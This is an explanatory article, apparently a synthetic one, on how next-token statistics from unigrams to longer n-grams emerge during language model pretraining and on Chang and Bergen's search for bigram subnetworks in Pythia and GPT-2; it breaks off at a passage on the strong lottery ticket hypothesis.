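# How the mechanisms behind simple next-token statistics change during pretraining, and whether they move from MLP layers into attention

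## Next-token statistics, the two kinds of layer, and saved checkpoints

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Some predictions need very little information. For example, "the" is likely after "to" whatever came earlier in the sentence, so a model that used only the current token would still do much better than chance. Language models learn regularities like this early in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which they learn to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and they learn subtler regularities later.

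Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist mainly of two kinds of layer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token position separately, while an attention layer carries information from one position to another. Predictions based on the current token alone seem to belong in the MLP layers, since they need no information from other positions. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched models for a small set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that makes such predictions by itself. These parameters were concentrated in the first MLP layer at every stage of training they examined, but the share in attention layers grew late in training. Whether this means that the mechanism moves depends partly on how the layers connect and partly on what "move" means.

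### Probabilities from counts

The simplest statistic is how often a token occurs at all. Dividing the count of "the" by the total number of tokens gives its unigram probability, which ignores context entirely. A bigram is a run of two tokens, and a bigram probability conditions on the current one:

P(next | current) = count(current, next) / count(current)

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last token from the n − 1 before it. A trigram model, for example, uses two tokens of context. A bigram prediction is a next-token prediction that depends only on the current token, whatever system makes it.

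Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next, so a worse prediction has a higher surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Pretraining lowers the average surprisal over the training text. The counts below are invented and describe a corpus of 32,000 tokens in which "to" occurs 800 times.

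| Next token | Count in corpus | Unigram probability | Unigram surprisal | Count after "to" | Bigram probability | Bigram surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2,000 | 0.0625 | 4.0 bits | 200 | 0.25 | 2.0 bits |
| a | 1,000 | 0.0313 | 5.0 bits | 50 | 0.0625 | 4.0 bits |
| be | 250 | 0.0078 | 7.0 bits | 100 | 0.125 | 3.0 bits |
| Paris | 2 | 0.00006 | 14.0 bits | 1 | 0.00125 | 9.6 bits |

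Knowing that the current token is "to" makes "be" sixteen times as likely. One more token of context would improve the prediction again. After "want to", "be" is even more likely and "the" is very unlikely. But as n-grams get longer, the corpus soon has too few examples of many of them to estimate their probabilities well. A trigram that never occurs in the corpus gets a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so practical n-gram models smooth their counts, for instance by mixing in the statistics of shorter n-grams.

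Comparing surprisals token by token also shows how similar two predictors are. The bigram correlation is the Pearson correlation between a language model's surprisals and a bigram model's surprisals over many tokens. A high correlation means the two models make similar predictions.

### The residual stream and the layers that add to it

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the computation in Pythia 70M, the smallest in a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. An embedding matrix has one row of 512 numbers for each of the 50,304 tokens in the model's vocabulary. A token's row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each of the model's six blocks adds the outputs of one attention layer and one MLP layer to this vector. An unembedding matrix then turns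 the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. Information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it, so several layers can contribute to a single prediction by each raising the score of the same token.

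An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately, using the same weights. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original size.

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads. The head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and every earlier one, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from the positions it reads, and in what form it adds the copy to the stream. Solinsky and Pakhomov use the example "The man I saw yesterday", which should be followed by "is" rather than "are", although the token "yesterday" doesn't indicate which is correct.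 In their proposed mechanism, a query at "yesterday" matches a key at "man", and the value and output matrices copy the information "singular" to the position of "yesterday".

A transformer with no layers reduces to the product UE, where E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. This product is a table with an entry for every pair of current and next tokens, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it can at best approximate bigram log-probabilities. The same direct path exists in every full-sized transformer, where it tends to supply word pairs that more general rules leave out, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Some bigram information can therefore sit outside both the attention and MLP layers.

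### Why Pythia's first MLP layer cannot use context

In GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, the two layers of a block run in series. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) writes the block out in two lines, where LN stands for layer normalization, a rescaling of the input:

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

output = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

Pythia runs them in parallel:

output = x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + MLP(LN₂(x))

The parallel layout was chosen for speed. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe the same design in an earlier EleutherAI model. When a model is split over many chips, the parallel block lets the chips combine the results of both layers in one exchange instead of two, which raised throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase. The two separate normalizations were an oversight that the team noticed too late to restart training, but they made no difference in small tests. Biderman,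 Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, then used the layout at every size for consistency, against the usual advice for models below 6 billion parameters, and found no loss of performance relative to comparable models.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* does not expect the difference to affect its own results much, but it matters a great deal for bigrams. GPT-2's first MLP layer receives input that includes the output of the first attention layer, so what it computes can depend on earlier tokens. Pythia's first MLP layer receives only the token embedding. In a post on how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out that one could replace this layer with a second embedding table, with one row per token, without changing the model's output. The layer's input also lacks the token's position, because Pythia's rotary scheme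 applies position only to the queries and keys inside attention, whereas GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding. Pythia's first MLP layer can therefore compute only a function of the current token at every checkpoint.

The first MLP layer's output is a function of the current token, but it is not yet a prediction of the next one. Later layers can use this "second embedding" in predictions that depend on several tokens. In the athlete study, attention heads in the second block carry this output from the first name to the surname, and later MLP layers look up the sport from the combination. From the second block on, every MLP layer's input includes attention's output, but the layer may or may not use that context.

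Attention can also produce a bigram prediction, because a head can read its own position. If a head in the first block puts all its weight there, its effect on the final scores, leaving normalization aside, is the product UOVE, where V and O are the head's value and output matrices. This product is another table of current tokens against next tokens, of the same form as the direct path. It is coarser than the table an MLP layer can produce, because the map from token to scores is linear and passes through the head's small internal dimension (64 in Pythia 70M). Trained models contain heads that read mostly their own position. Elhage and colleagues mention some that may delete information from the stream, and in the athlete study an important head in Pythia 2.8B typically reads the surname itself when it runs at that position.

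Bigram parameters inside attention layers are therefore not evidence that the model has begun to use context for these predictions. Chang and Bergen count the value-output and query-key parameters separately, and observe that a bigram prediction doesn't require attending to earlier tokens, which is what the query-key matrices are mainly for. Those matrices may still contribute slightly. If all of a head's query and key parameters are zero, it spreads its attention evenly over every position it can read, so at the hundredth token only 1% falls on the current one. The head needs some query-key parameters to keep its attention on the current position.

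### What Pythia and OLMo save during training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at a given training step. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (before training), at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so the full run processes about 300 billion. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a large English text collection called the Pile, and a second set of eight on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model received the same data in the same order, so data order cannot explain a difference between two sizes.

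Pythia's checkpoints are dense at the start of training, but none were saved between step 512, at about 1.1 billion tokens, and step 1,000, at 2.1 billion. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens for the emergence of induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Only two checkpoints fall in that range, at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

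OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the other open model family that matters for these questions, and it also has public checkpoints from the middle of training. Tigges and colleagues left it out because some of its checkpoints were missing when they wrote.

### Circuits, ablation, necessity and sufficiency

To test where a model carries out a function, many researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections that the model uses for one task. In a standard example, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues test a candidate circuit by running it on this sentence while replacing the activations outside it with those from a corrupted version, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is faithful to the model's behavior. They look for the smallest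 circuit that retains at least 80% of the full model's performance.

An ablation removes or corrupts a component to see what the model loses. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, list three common methods, which replace the component's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on some other input. The choice of method can change which circuit a search recovers. Chang and Bergen set parameters to zero rather than outputs. Their bigram subnetwork is a subset of parameters that still makes bigram predictions when all other parameters except the embeddings and normalization parameters are set to zero.

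A circuit is sufficient for a behavior if adding it to an empty or minimal network produces that behavior. It is necessary if ablating it from the full model makes the behavior disappear. A component that performs one indispensable step of a task is necessary but not sufficient. If two components can each do the whole task, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary.

Comparing circuits can also mislead, because two checkpoints whose circuits look different may well be running the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's inputs, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

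### Three things that "migration" could mean

The strictest sense of migration is transfer, in which one component starts performing a function and another stops. In spreading, more components become involved in a function, and the original ones stay involved. In head replacement, one attention head takes over another's role while the overall method stays the same, as when a different head copies "Mary". Ablations at an early and a late checkpoint would distinguish these three cases.

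| Sense | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from MLP to attention | Ablating the MLP layer destroys the prediction; ablating attention hardly matters | Ablating attention destroys the prediction; ablating the MLP layer hardly matters |
| Spreading from MLP to attention | Ablating the MLP layer destroys the prediction; ablating attention hardly matters | Ablating either one damages the prediction |
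| Head replacement | Ablating head A damages the task | Ablating head A hardly matters; ablating head B damages the task, and B now copies what A used to copy |

If a function has spread until the MLP layer and the attention layer can each perform the whole function, ablating one of them changes little, and only ablating both together shows that either was involved. If the MLP layer stops contributing and no other component starts, the model has lost the function.

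Shares are also easy to misread because attention's share can rise without the number of parameters in MLP layers falling. In a hypothetical set of bigram parameters, suppose the number in attention grows from 100 early in training to 300 at the end, while the number in MLP layers is 900 at both points. Attention's share rises from 10% to 25%.

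## What model outputs show: single tokens, pairs, then longer patterns

The easiest way to follow next-token statistics through training is to compare a model's predictions at each checkpoint with those of n-gram models, because this requires no knowledge of the model's layers. Several groups have done this for models of very different designs, and all found that the predictions first come to resemble single-token frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then the probabilities of longer n-grams. They agree less on when these changes happen, partly because they measure them differently.

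### Frequencies, then pairs

Four years before *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen trained four models with 37 to 109 million parameters for *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021). Two were transformers, one in the style of GPT-2 and one in the style of BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. The other two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that pass a running state from token to token and have no attention layers.

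The study was mainly about when models learn the words that children learn early, but its learning curves also showed that, early in training, the surprisals of many words moved toward the values that raw frequency would give. This happened even for "lollipop". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary gives every word a surprisal of 14.9 bits, but "lollipop" is so rare that its frequency-based surprisal is higher, so predictions of it got worse before they got better.

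To check this over all tokens, Chang and Bergen used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a reference distribution P and the model's prediction Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The result is the average extra surprisal, in bits, that the model would incur if the tokens came from P, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. All four models approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. While they were approaching it, their divergence from the bigram distribution also fell, but mostly because frequent tokens also tend to have high bigram probabilities. The later part of the curve is more informative, because the models kept approaching the bigram distribution while moving away from the unigram distribution, before eventually moving away from the bigram distribution too.

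This was less surprising in the LSTMs, which process tokens in sequence, than in the transformers. GPT-2 and BERT learn what each position means from scratch, so nothing in their design favors the adjacent token. Chang and Bergen suggested that the phases come from the task of predicting words from text, regardless of architecture.

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, reached a similar result with grammar tests. They used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical sentence and one containing an error. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They correlated a small GPT-2-style model's 67 accuracies with those of n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model fell quickly. From then on the correlation with the bigram model was the highest, though it also peaked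 early and declined. On some tests the model even got worse with training. An n-gram model can easily learn to solve one of these tests by always preferring "she" or "he" to "herself" or "himself".

Choshen and colleagues also trained a variant that ignores word order and replaces attention with a plain average over the preceding tokens. At the very start of training, this variant matched the normal model better than any n-gram model did. Early predictions therefore seem to depend a little on which words occurred earlier, in any order, which n-grams don't capture. Attention heads also compute roughly a plain average before their query and key matrices have learned to single out positions.

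### Five peaks in order

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) extended the comparison to 5-grams in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters five times, with different random seeds and data orders, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, they recorded the model's surprisal for the same million tokens of unseen text. They then correlated these surprisals with those from n-gram models built on the training data. The n-gram models used a shorter n-gram wherever the longer one had never occurred in that data.

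The correlation with the unigram model peaked around step 1,000, after about 33 million tokens. Those with the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order. Even at the peaks, the resemblance was loose. Pearson correlation also ignores differences in scale, so a model's predictions can correlate highly with a bigram model's while being much more or less confident.

Generated text changed similarly. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a period. At step 1,000, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first", and by step 10,000 they mostly wrote coherent sentences. "Of the first" is a chain of common pairs, although the models' surprisals at that step were closest to the unigram model's. The sampling method probably explains the mismatch. Chang and colleagues generated text with a setting that strongly favors the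 likeliest tokens, so even a slight dependence on the current token can decide the output. The surprisal correlation, however, covers all tokens, including the many rare ones whose surprisal depends mostly on frequency.

The order of the phases isn't specific to one run. The five runs were most similar at almost exactly the point when they matched the unigram model. They then diverged slightly until about the 5-gram peak before converging again. After step 1,000, the correlation between any two runs stayed above 0.95.

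Pythia's unigram phase comes at a different point in training from the GPT-2-style model's, whether measured in steps or tokens. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured the rank correlation between Pythia 70M's surprisals and word frequency in the data it had seen so far. They used only words with a metaphorical meaning, about 15,000 of them, so the exact values may not hold for all text. The correlation was 0.39 at step 32, 0.95 at step 128 and 0.71 at step 1,000, and it settled at about 0.60. The peak at step 128 came after 268 million tokens. That is eight times as many tokens as the GPT-2-style model needed, but about an eighth as many steps, because Pythia processes far more tokens per step.

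### Text that contains only n-gram statistics

Correlations on ordinary text have a weakness because good predictors of real text make similar predictions. For example, a model that uses two tokens of context will agree with a bigram model much of the time. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, avoided this problem by testing Pythia on artificial text that had no patterns longer than token pairs.

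They counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training data, and used the counts to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens. In bigram text, the generator draws each token using only the one before it, so neighboring tokens go together as they do in English, but the sequence as a whole is nonsense. They made trigram and 4-gram text in the same way from a subset of the Pile. On bigram text, the true bigram probabilities give an average loss of 2.04 bits per byte, and no predictor can do better. The corresponding limit for unigram text is 2.89.

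Belrose and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at each checkpoint. The loss on unigram and bigram text fell steeply, reached a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. The loss on trigram and 4-gram text never rose, though it leveled off for a while on trigram text. Changing the random seed made very little difference. They also retrained two small models with a much longer warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate increases, and the curves kept roughly the same shape.

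Unlike a falling correlation, the rise in loss on bigram text shows that the model has begun to respond to something the text doesn't contain, such as a longer pattern. Each token in this text depends only on the one before it, so earlier tokens carry no further information about what comes next.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall in loss to in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to the text it has read so far. To check this, they measured Pythia 12B's loss at each position in the bigram sequences. At early checkpoints, the loss was about the same at every position. After step 8,000, it was lower at later positions, so the model predicted better as it read more of the sequence. The later fall is therefore poor evidence that the bigram statistics stored in the parameters have regained their influence. In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training.

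The two kinds of test place Pythia's bigram phase at different training steps. The loss on bigram text reaches its first low by step 256, whereas Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that correlation with bigrams and trigrams peaks around step 1,000. This is probably because any use of longer context immediately raises the loss on bigram text. On real text, a model that is starting to learn trigrams may still be getting closer to the bigram model, because it is getting closer to what people write, which the bigram model also approximates. The timing of the correlation peak is also uncertain, since Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

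Belrose and colleagues see these phases as one case of neural networks' general tendency to learn simple statistics first. They make the connection exact by defining x(t, v) as 1 if token v is at position t and 0 otherwise. The average of x(t, v) over many texts is a unigram probability. The average of the product x(t, v) · x(t+1, w) is the probability that v and w occur next to each other, a bigram statistic. Unigrams thus correspond to the means of the data, and bigrams to averages of products of two variables, as in a covariance. Similarly, image classifiers do well early in training on synthetic images that share only the means and covariances of a class, and they often lose this ability later.

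### The same phases in 1,418 model checkpoints

The most complete account is by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analyzed 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models:

- Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including ten seeds for each of the smaller sizes, all trained on the Pile
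- GPT-2-style models with 117 and 345 million parameters, four seeds of each, trained on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText
- 18 new models of about 150 million parameters, six each of the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures, also trained on OpenWebText.

The test material was about 78,000 words in sentence contexts that don't occur in either training corpus. For each word, the researchers compared the model's log-probability (surprisal with the sign reversed) with three kinds of predictor: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability for n from 2 to 5, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, computed from word vectors produced by a separate program.

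The correlations peaked in order of n in every group. After peaking, the correlations with short n-grams fell further in larger models than in small ones. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with an "∞-gram" model, which uses the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus. The correlation between the Pythia models and the ∞-gram model rises, peaks, and then stays level or drops only slightly.

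Since frequent words also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression at each checkpoint, which estimates the separate contribution of frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity. It divides training into three phases:

1. The weight on frequency rises sharply from about zero, and the weight on similarity rises with it. The weight on 5-gram probability dips slightly below zero.
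2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on 5-gram probability rises.
3. Both change more slowly and begin to level off.

Together, the three predictors explain the most variance in the models' log-probabilities at the peak of the first phase, when the models have learned little beyond word frequency. At that peak, the predictors explain 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then falls, most of all in the largest models, but after the earliest steps it never drops below half.

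Even at the end of training, word frequency still has a positive weight of its own. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models give common words more probability than the 5-gram statistics justify. Some of this extra probability may be reasonable, however, because their 5-gram model uses shorter n-grams only when the longer one never occurs, and a better estimate would mix in the shorter ones more often.

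The phases also correspond to how well the models predict human reading times. People spend less time on words with a higher bigram probability, and Michaelov and Levy found that Pythia's surprisals predict reading times best at about the checkpoints where those surprisals are most n-gram-like. In one set of eye-tracking data, the match to bigrams and the match to first-pass reading time had a correlation of 0.99 across Pythia checkpoints. Such correlations only describe how similar the curves are, because checkpoints from one run aren't independent observations. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes this in a similar comparison on Chinese text.

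### Models without attention go through the same phases

Mamba and RWKV, unlike transformers, have no attention layers. They summarize the preceding text in a fixed-size state instead of accessing each earlier position directly. If the phases depended on how attention develops, these models should behave differently from transformers.

The 18 new models saw the same text, and models with the same seed saw it in the same order. From step 80 onward, any two models' predictions at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, whatever their architectures. Together with the 2021 LSTM results, this is good evidence that the order of the phases comes from the task and the data rather than the architecture. A transformer's move from bigram-like to 5-gram-like outputs is therefore not evidence that its bigram mechanism has moved into attention, since models with no attention layers make the same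 change.

The comparison covers only the beginning of training, because the new models stopped after about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. It can't show whether the architectures diverge later in training, when attention's share of the bigram subnetwork grows.

A transformer needs attention to use the previous token as well as the current one, so when Pythia's outputs move from bigrams toward longer n-grams, attention must already be contributing to its predictions. This shift doesn't mark exactly where predictions begin to need attention, because Michaelov and colleagues counted n-grams in words to make models with different tokenizers comparable. Even a word-level bigram prediction may need attention if the preceding word consists of several tokens.

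### What a falling bigram correlation leaves open

When a model's bigram correlation falls, its predictions have changed, but the fall doesn't show what happened to the mechanism that produced the bigram predictions. Training may have erased it. It may still work as before, while later additions to the residual stream outweigh its output. Or other parts of the model may have come to rely on its output to make their own predictions.

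The invented example below gives a model's scores for "the" and "be" after "want to". A bigram mechanism uses only "to" and scores "the" higher. The full model scores "be" higher by the same margin in all three cases.

| Fate of the bigram mechanism | Its scores (the / be) | Scores from the rest of the model | Total | Total if the mechanism is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
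| Outvoted | 2 / 1 | −2 / 3 | 0 / 4 | −2 / 3 |
| Built upon | 2 / 1 | −2 / 3, computed from the mechanism's output | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

Only the last column fully separates the three cases, and we can't fill it in by comparing normal outputs. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features eventually eclipse the early n-gram features in a form of "catastrophic forgetting", and that larger models have room to retain more of the n-gram features. This explanation has the same ambiguity, because an eclipsed feature may still be intact rather than forgotten.

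The correlation that remains at the end of training doesn't show whether models keep a bigram mechanism either. Chang and Bergen report final bigram correlations of 0.74 for Pythia 70M and 0.63 for Pythia 1B, but a model with no bigram mechanism would still have a substantial correlation if it predicted real text well. The bigram subnetworks inside the models are stronger evidence against complete erasure, because they persist after the bigram phase of the outputs ends.

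Outputs can also stay the same while the mechanism changes. Chang and colleagues note that a model may use different internal strategies to reach the same surprisal at two points in training, for example by relying on frequency at first and on more nuanced reasoning later. If an attention head attending to its own position took over bigram prediction from the MLP layer and produced the same scores, the bigram correlation would not change.

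## Finding the parameters that predict from the current token alone

Chang and Bergen looked for a working bigram mechanism among the parameters of trained models, because comparing outputs can't show whether a model still contains one. They took Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters and searched each for a small subset of parameters that makes bigram predictions when the rest are set to zero. They couldn't try every subset, because Pythia 1B has 805 million parameters that a search could keep or remove, and the number of possible subsets has more than 240 million digits.

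### Continuous sparsification

A mask has a 1 for every parameter to keep and a 0 for every parameter to remove. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can't optimize such a list directly, because it works through many small changes and there is nothing between 0 and 1 to change to. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, got around this by attaching a new trainable number m to each parameter and passing it through a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

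mask value = 1 / (1 + e^(−βm))

When β is 1, the curve is gentle and the mask only weakens parameters. As β grows, the curve approaches a step, so any positive m gives a mask value of almost 1 and any negative m almost 0. The search begins as an easy, smooth problem and gradually becomes the all-or-nothing choice the researchers care about.

Savarese and colleagues wanted to compress image classifiers, and they trained the parameters and the mask together. *Break It Down* (2023) instead applied the method to a frozen model, to reveal structure that was already there. Chang and Bergen also freeze the model, so their search can remove parameters but never adjust them. It works as follows:

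1. Every m starts at zero, which makes every mask value 0.5.
2. The search multiplies each frozen parameter by its mask value, runs the masked model on 32 sequences of 128 tokens of English web text, and computes a loss.
3. It changes each m slightly to lower the loss, and raises β by 0.1%.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until few mask values are undecided. The number between 0.1 and 0.9 must be less than 1% of the number above 0.9.
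5. It rounds the mask to zeros and ones.

This takes 5,000 to 10,000 steps. If β starts at 1, it reaches about 148 after 5,000 steps, which raises the mask value for m = 0.02 from 0.505 to 0.95.

The loss has two terms:

Loss = CrossEntropy(P, masked model) + λ‖M‖₁ / |M|

P is the bigram distribution for the current token. The cross-entropy is the average surprisal the masked model would have if the next tokens came from P. It equals a constant that the mask can't affect plus the KL divergence between P and the model's prediction, so lowering it brings the predictions closer to P. In the second term, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of all mask values and |M| is the number of them, so the term is λ times the average mask value and penalizes keeping parameters. Neither term favors any particular layer.

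With λ at 0, the search keeps about half of the parameters, because most of them start at 0.5 and are not pushed strongly either way. Chang and Bergen tried eight values of λ up to 1,000. For their detailed analyses, they chose the sparsest subnetwork whose bigram correlation was within 0.04 of the correlation at λ = 0. This meant λ = 10 for Pythia 160M and λ = 100 for Pythia 1B. Because the penalty is averaged over the parameters, these two settings penalize each parameter by almost the same amount.

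The search never masks the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix or the layer normalization parameters. Every subnetwork therefore keeps the model's trained embeddings, which account for much of its ability to predict from the current token.

### Size of the subnetworks

Chang and Bergen found a subnetwork with a bigram correlation above 0.95 in each of the eight models they tested. The table shows four of those models. "Best" is the highest correlation at any sparsity, and the last three columns describe the sparse subnetworks chosen for further analysis.

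| Model | Full model's correlation | Best subnetwork's correlation | Sparse subnetwork's correlation | Parameters kept | Share of maskable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million | 8.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million | 0.17% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million | 0.10% |

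The subnetworks are much closer to a bigram model than the full models are. Pythia 1B's subnetwork also generates text that looks like a chain of common word pairs, with phrases such as "the best way to the same time".

As the search keeps more parameters, the correlation rises, then levels off at roughly 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the model. That is about half of the maskable parameters in Pythia 70M but only about 1% of those in Pythia 1B. The task doesn't grow with the model, since all the Pythia models have the same vocabulary, so it makes sense that the subnetwork doesn't grow either.

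The 0.17% figure excludes the embeddings, however. In Pythia 1B, the embedding and unembedding matrices together contain about 200 million parameters, almost 150 times as many as the sparse subnetwork. A full table of bigram probabilities for 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries, and 1.4 million parameters can't hold much of it, so most of the information about which tokens follow which must be in the embeddings. The subnetwork probably turns a vector that identifies the current token into one that the unembedding matrix can convert into a prediction.

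### The first layer's rotation toward the next token

To see where this translation happens, Chang and Bergen recorded the residual stream at every layer for 128,000 tokens. For each layer, they used regression to fit two matrices. One maps the layer's vectors to the embeddings of the current tokens, and the other maps them to the final vectors, from which the model computes its predictions.

They then measured how much each matrix rotates its input. The matrix's eigenvalues are in general complex numbers a + bi, where the size of an eigenvalue describes stretching and its angle, arctan(b/a), describes rotation. For example, an eigenvalue of 1 + i corresponds to a rotation of 45 degrees. Chang and Bergen ignored the stretching because a feature that grows along its own direction still carries the same information. They used the median angle as a rough distance between a layer and the current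 or next token.

In GPT-2 large, most of the rotation happens in the first layer, where the residual stream's angle to the current-token embeddings grows from 0 to 56.2 degrees and its angle to the final vectors shrinks from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this, though the effect is weaker in Pythia 1B's. In Pythia 160M's subnetwork, the first layer increases the angle to the current-token embeddings from 0 to 47.0 degrees and reduces the angle to the final vectors from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subsets with the same number of parameters in each part of the model produce far less rotation.

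A second comparison measures how activations vary together within each layer, and how similar this pattern is across layers. In Pythia 1B, the embeddings differ sharply from every later layer, and the later layers form groups. The subnetwork reproduces much of this structure with 0.17% of the maskable parameters. In a random subset of the same size, the activations pass through almost unchanged, so all the layers look alike.

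These controls are easy to beat, though, because any network that turns current-token embeddings into next-token predictions has to transform them somewhere, and a random subset makes no such predictions. It is more interesting that the change happens in the same layer as in the full model. Even this might partly result from the search, which concentrates parameters in the first MLP layer even when the model is untrained.

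### Ablation and optimal pruning

To test whether the full model depends on the bigram subnetwork, Chang and Bergen set the subnetwork's parameters to zero and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of unseen text. The loss rose drastically, and the models just repeated one frequent token, which in GPT-2 large was a line break. Removing a random set of parameters of the same size, with the same distribution over the parts of the model, had almost no effect.

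The ablation damages much more than bigram predictions. By Chang and Bergen's definition, ablating an ideal bigram circuit would leave a model that does everything except make bigram predictions. They therefore claim only that the subnetworks are necessary for "reasonable" next-token predictions. We would expect this collapse if the rest of the model builds on a bigram mechanism's output, but the first layer also supplies information that later layers need for many other purposes, and losing that would be just as harmful.

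A few parameters could account for much of the damage. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that two OLMo models depend critically on certain individual weights, called super weights, which magnitude alone doesn't identify. If a bigram subnetwork contained weights like these, removing it would severely damage the model whatever the other parameters did, while a random subset would probably miss them. The ablation method also matters, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that it can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

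In their other test, Chang and Bergen ran the same search for a masked model that matches the full model's predictions instead of the bigram distribution. They call the results "optimal" subnetworks because they are the best approximations to the full model that the search finds at a given size. As λ increased and these subnetworks shrank, their predictions became more similar to a bigram model's than to the full model's. When very few parameters are available, bigram prediction is apparently an efficient way to approximate a language model.

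The optimal subnetworks also share many parameters with the bigram subnetworks. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork has 0.93% of the maskable parameters and includes 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork. This is 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance, or about 524,000 shared parameters instead of 34,000. Chang and Bergen calculated the chance overlap separately within each block of parameters, so it accounts for both searches selecting more parameters from the same parts of the model. The ratio is only 3.8 in Pythia 160M, but the subnetworks there are so large that the highest possible ratio was 6.2.

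This overlap is good evidence that the choice of parameters isn't arbitrary, since the second search never used bigram probabilities. However, the two searches aren't fully independent, because they start from the same frozen parameters and mask values and arrive at nearly the same behavior at high sparsity. The overlap shows that certain parameters are especially useful for building a small bigram predictor out of Pythia 1B, but the full model might use them differently.

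### Bigram predictions from random networks

A search over masks can also create a function that no one trained the network to perform. According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough random network already contains subnetworks that perform as well as a trained one. For example, if a network needs a connection of a certain strength and has 20 random connections available, it can choose from more than a million subsets of them, and the sum of one subset is likely to be very close to the target.

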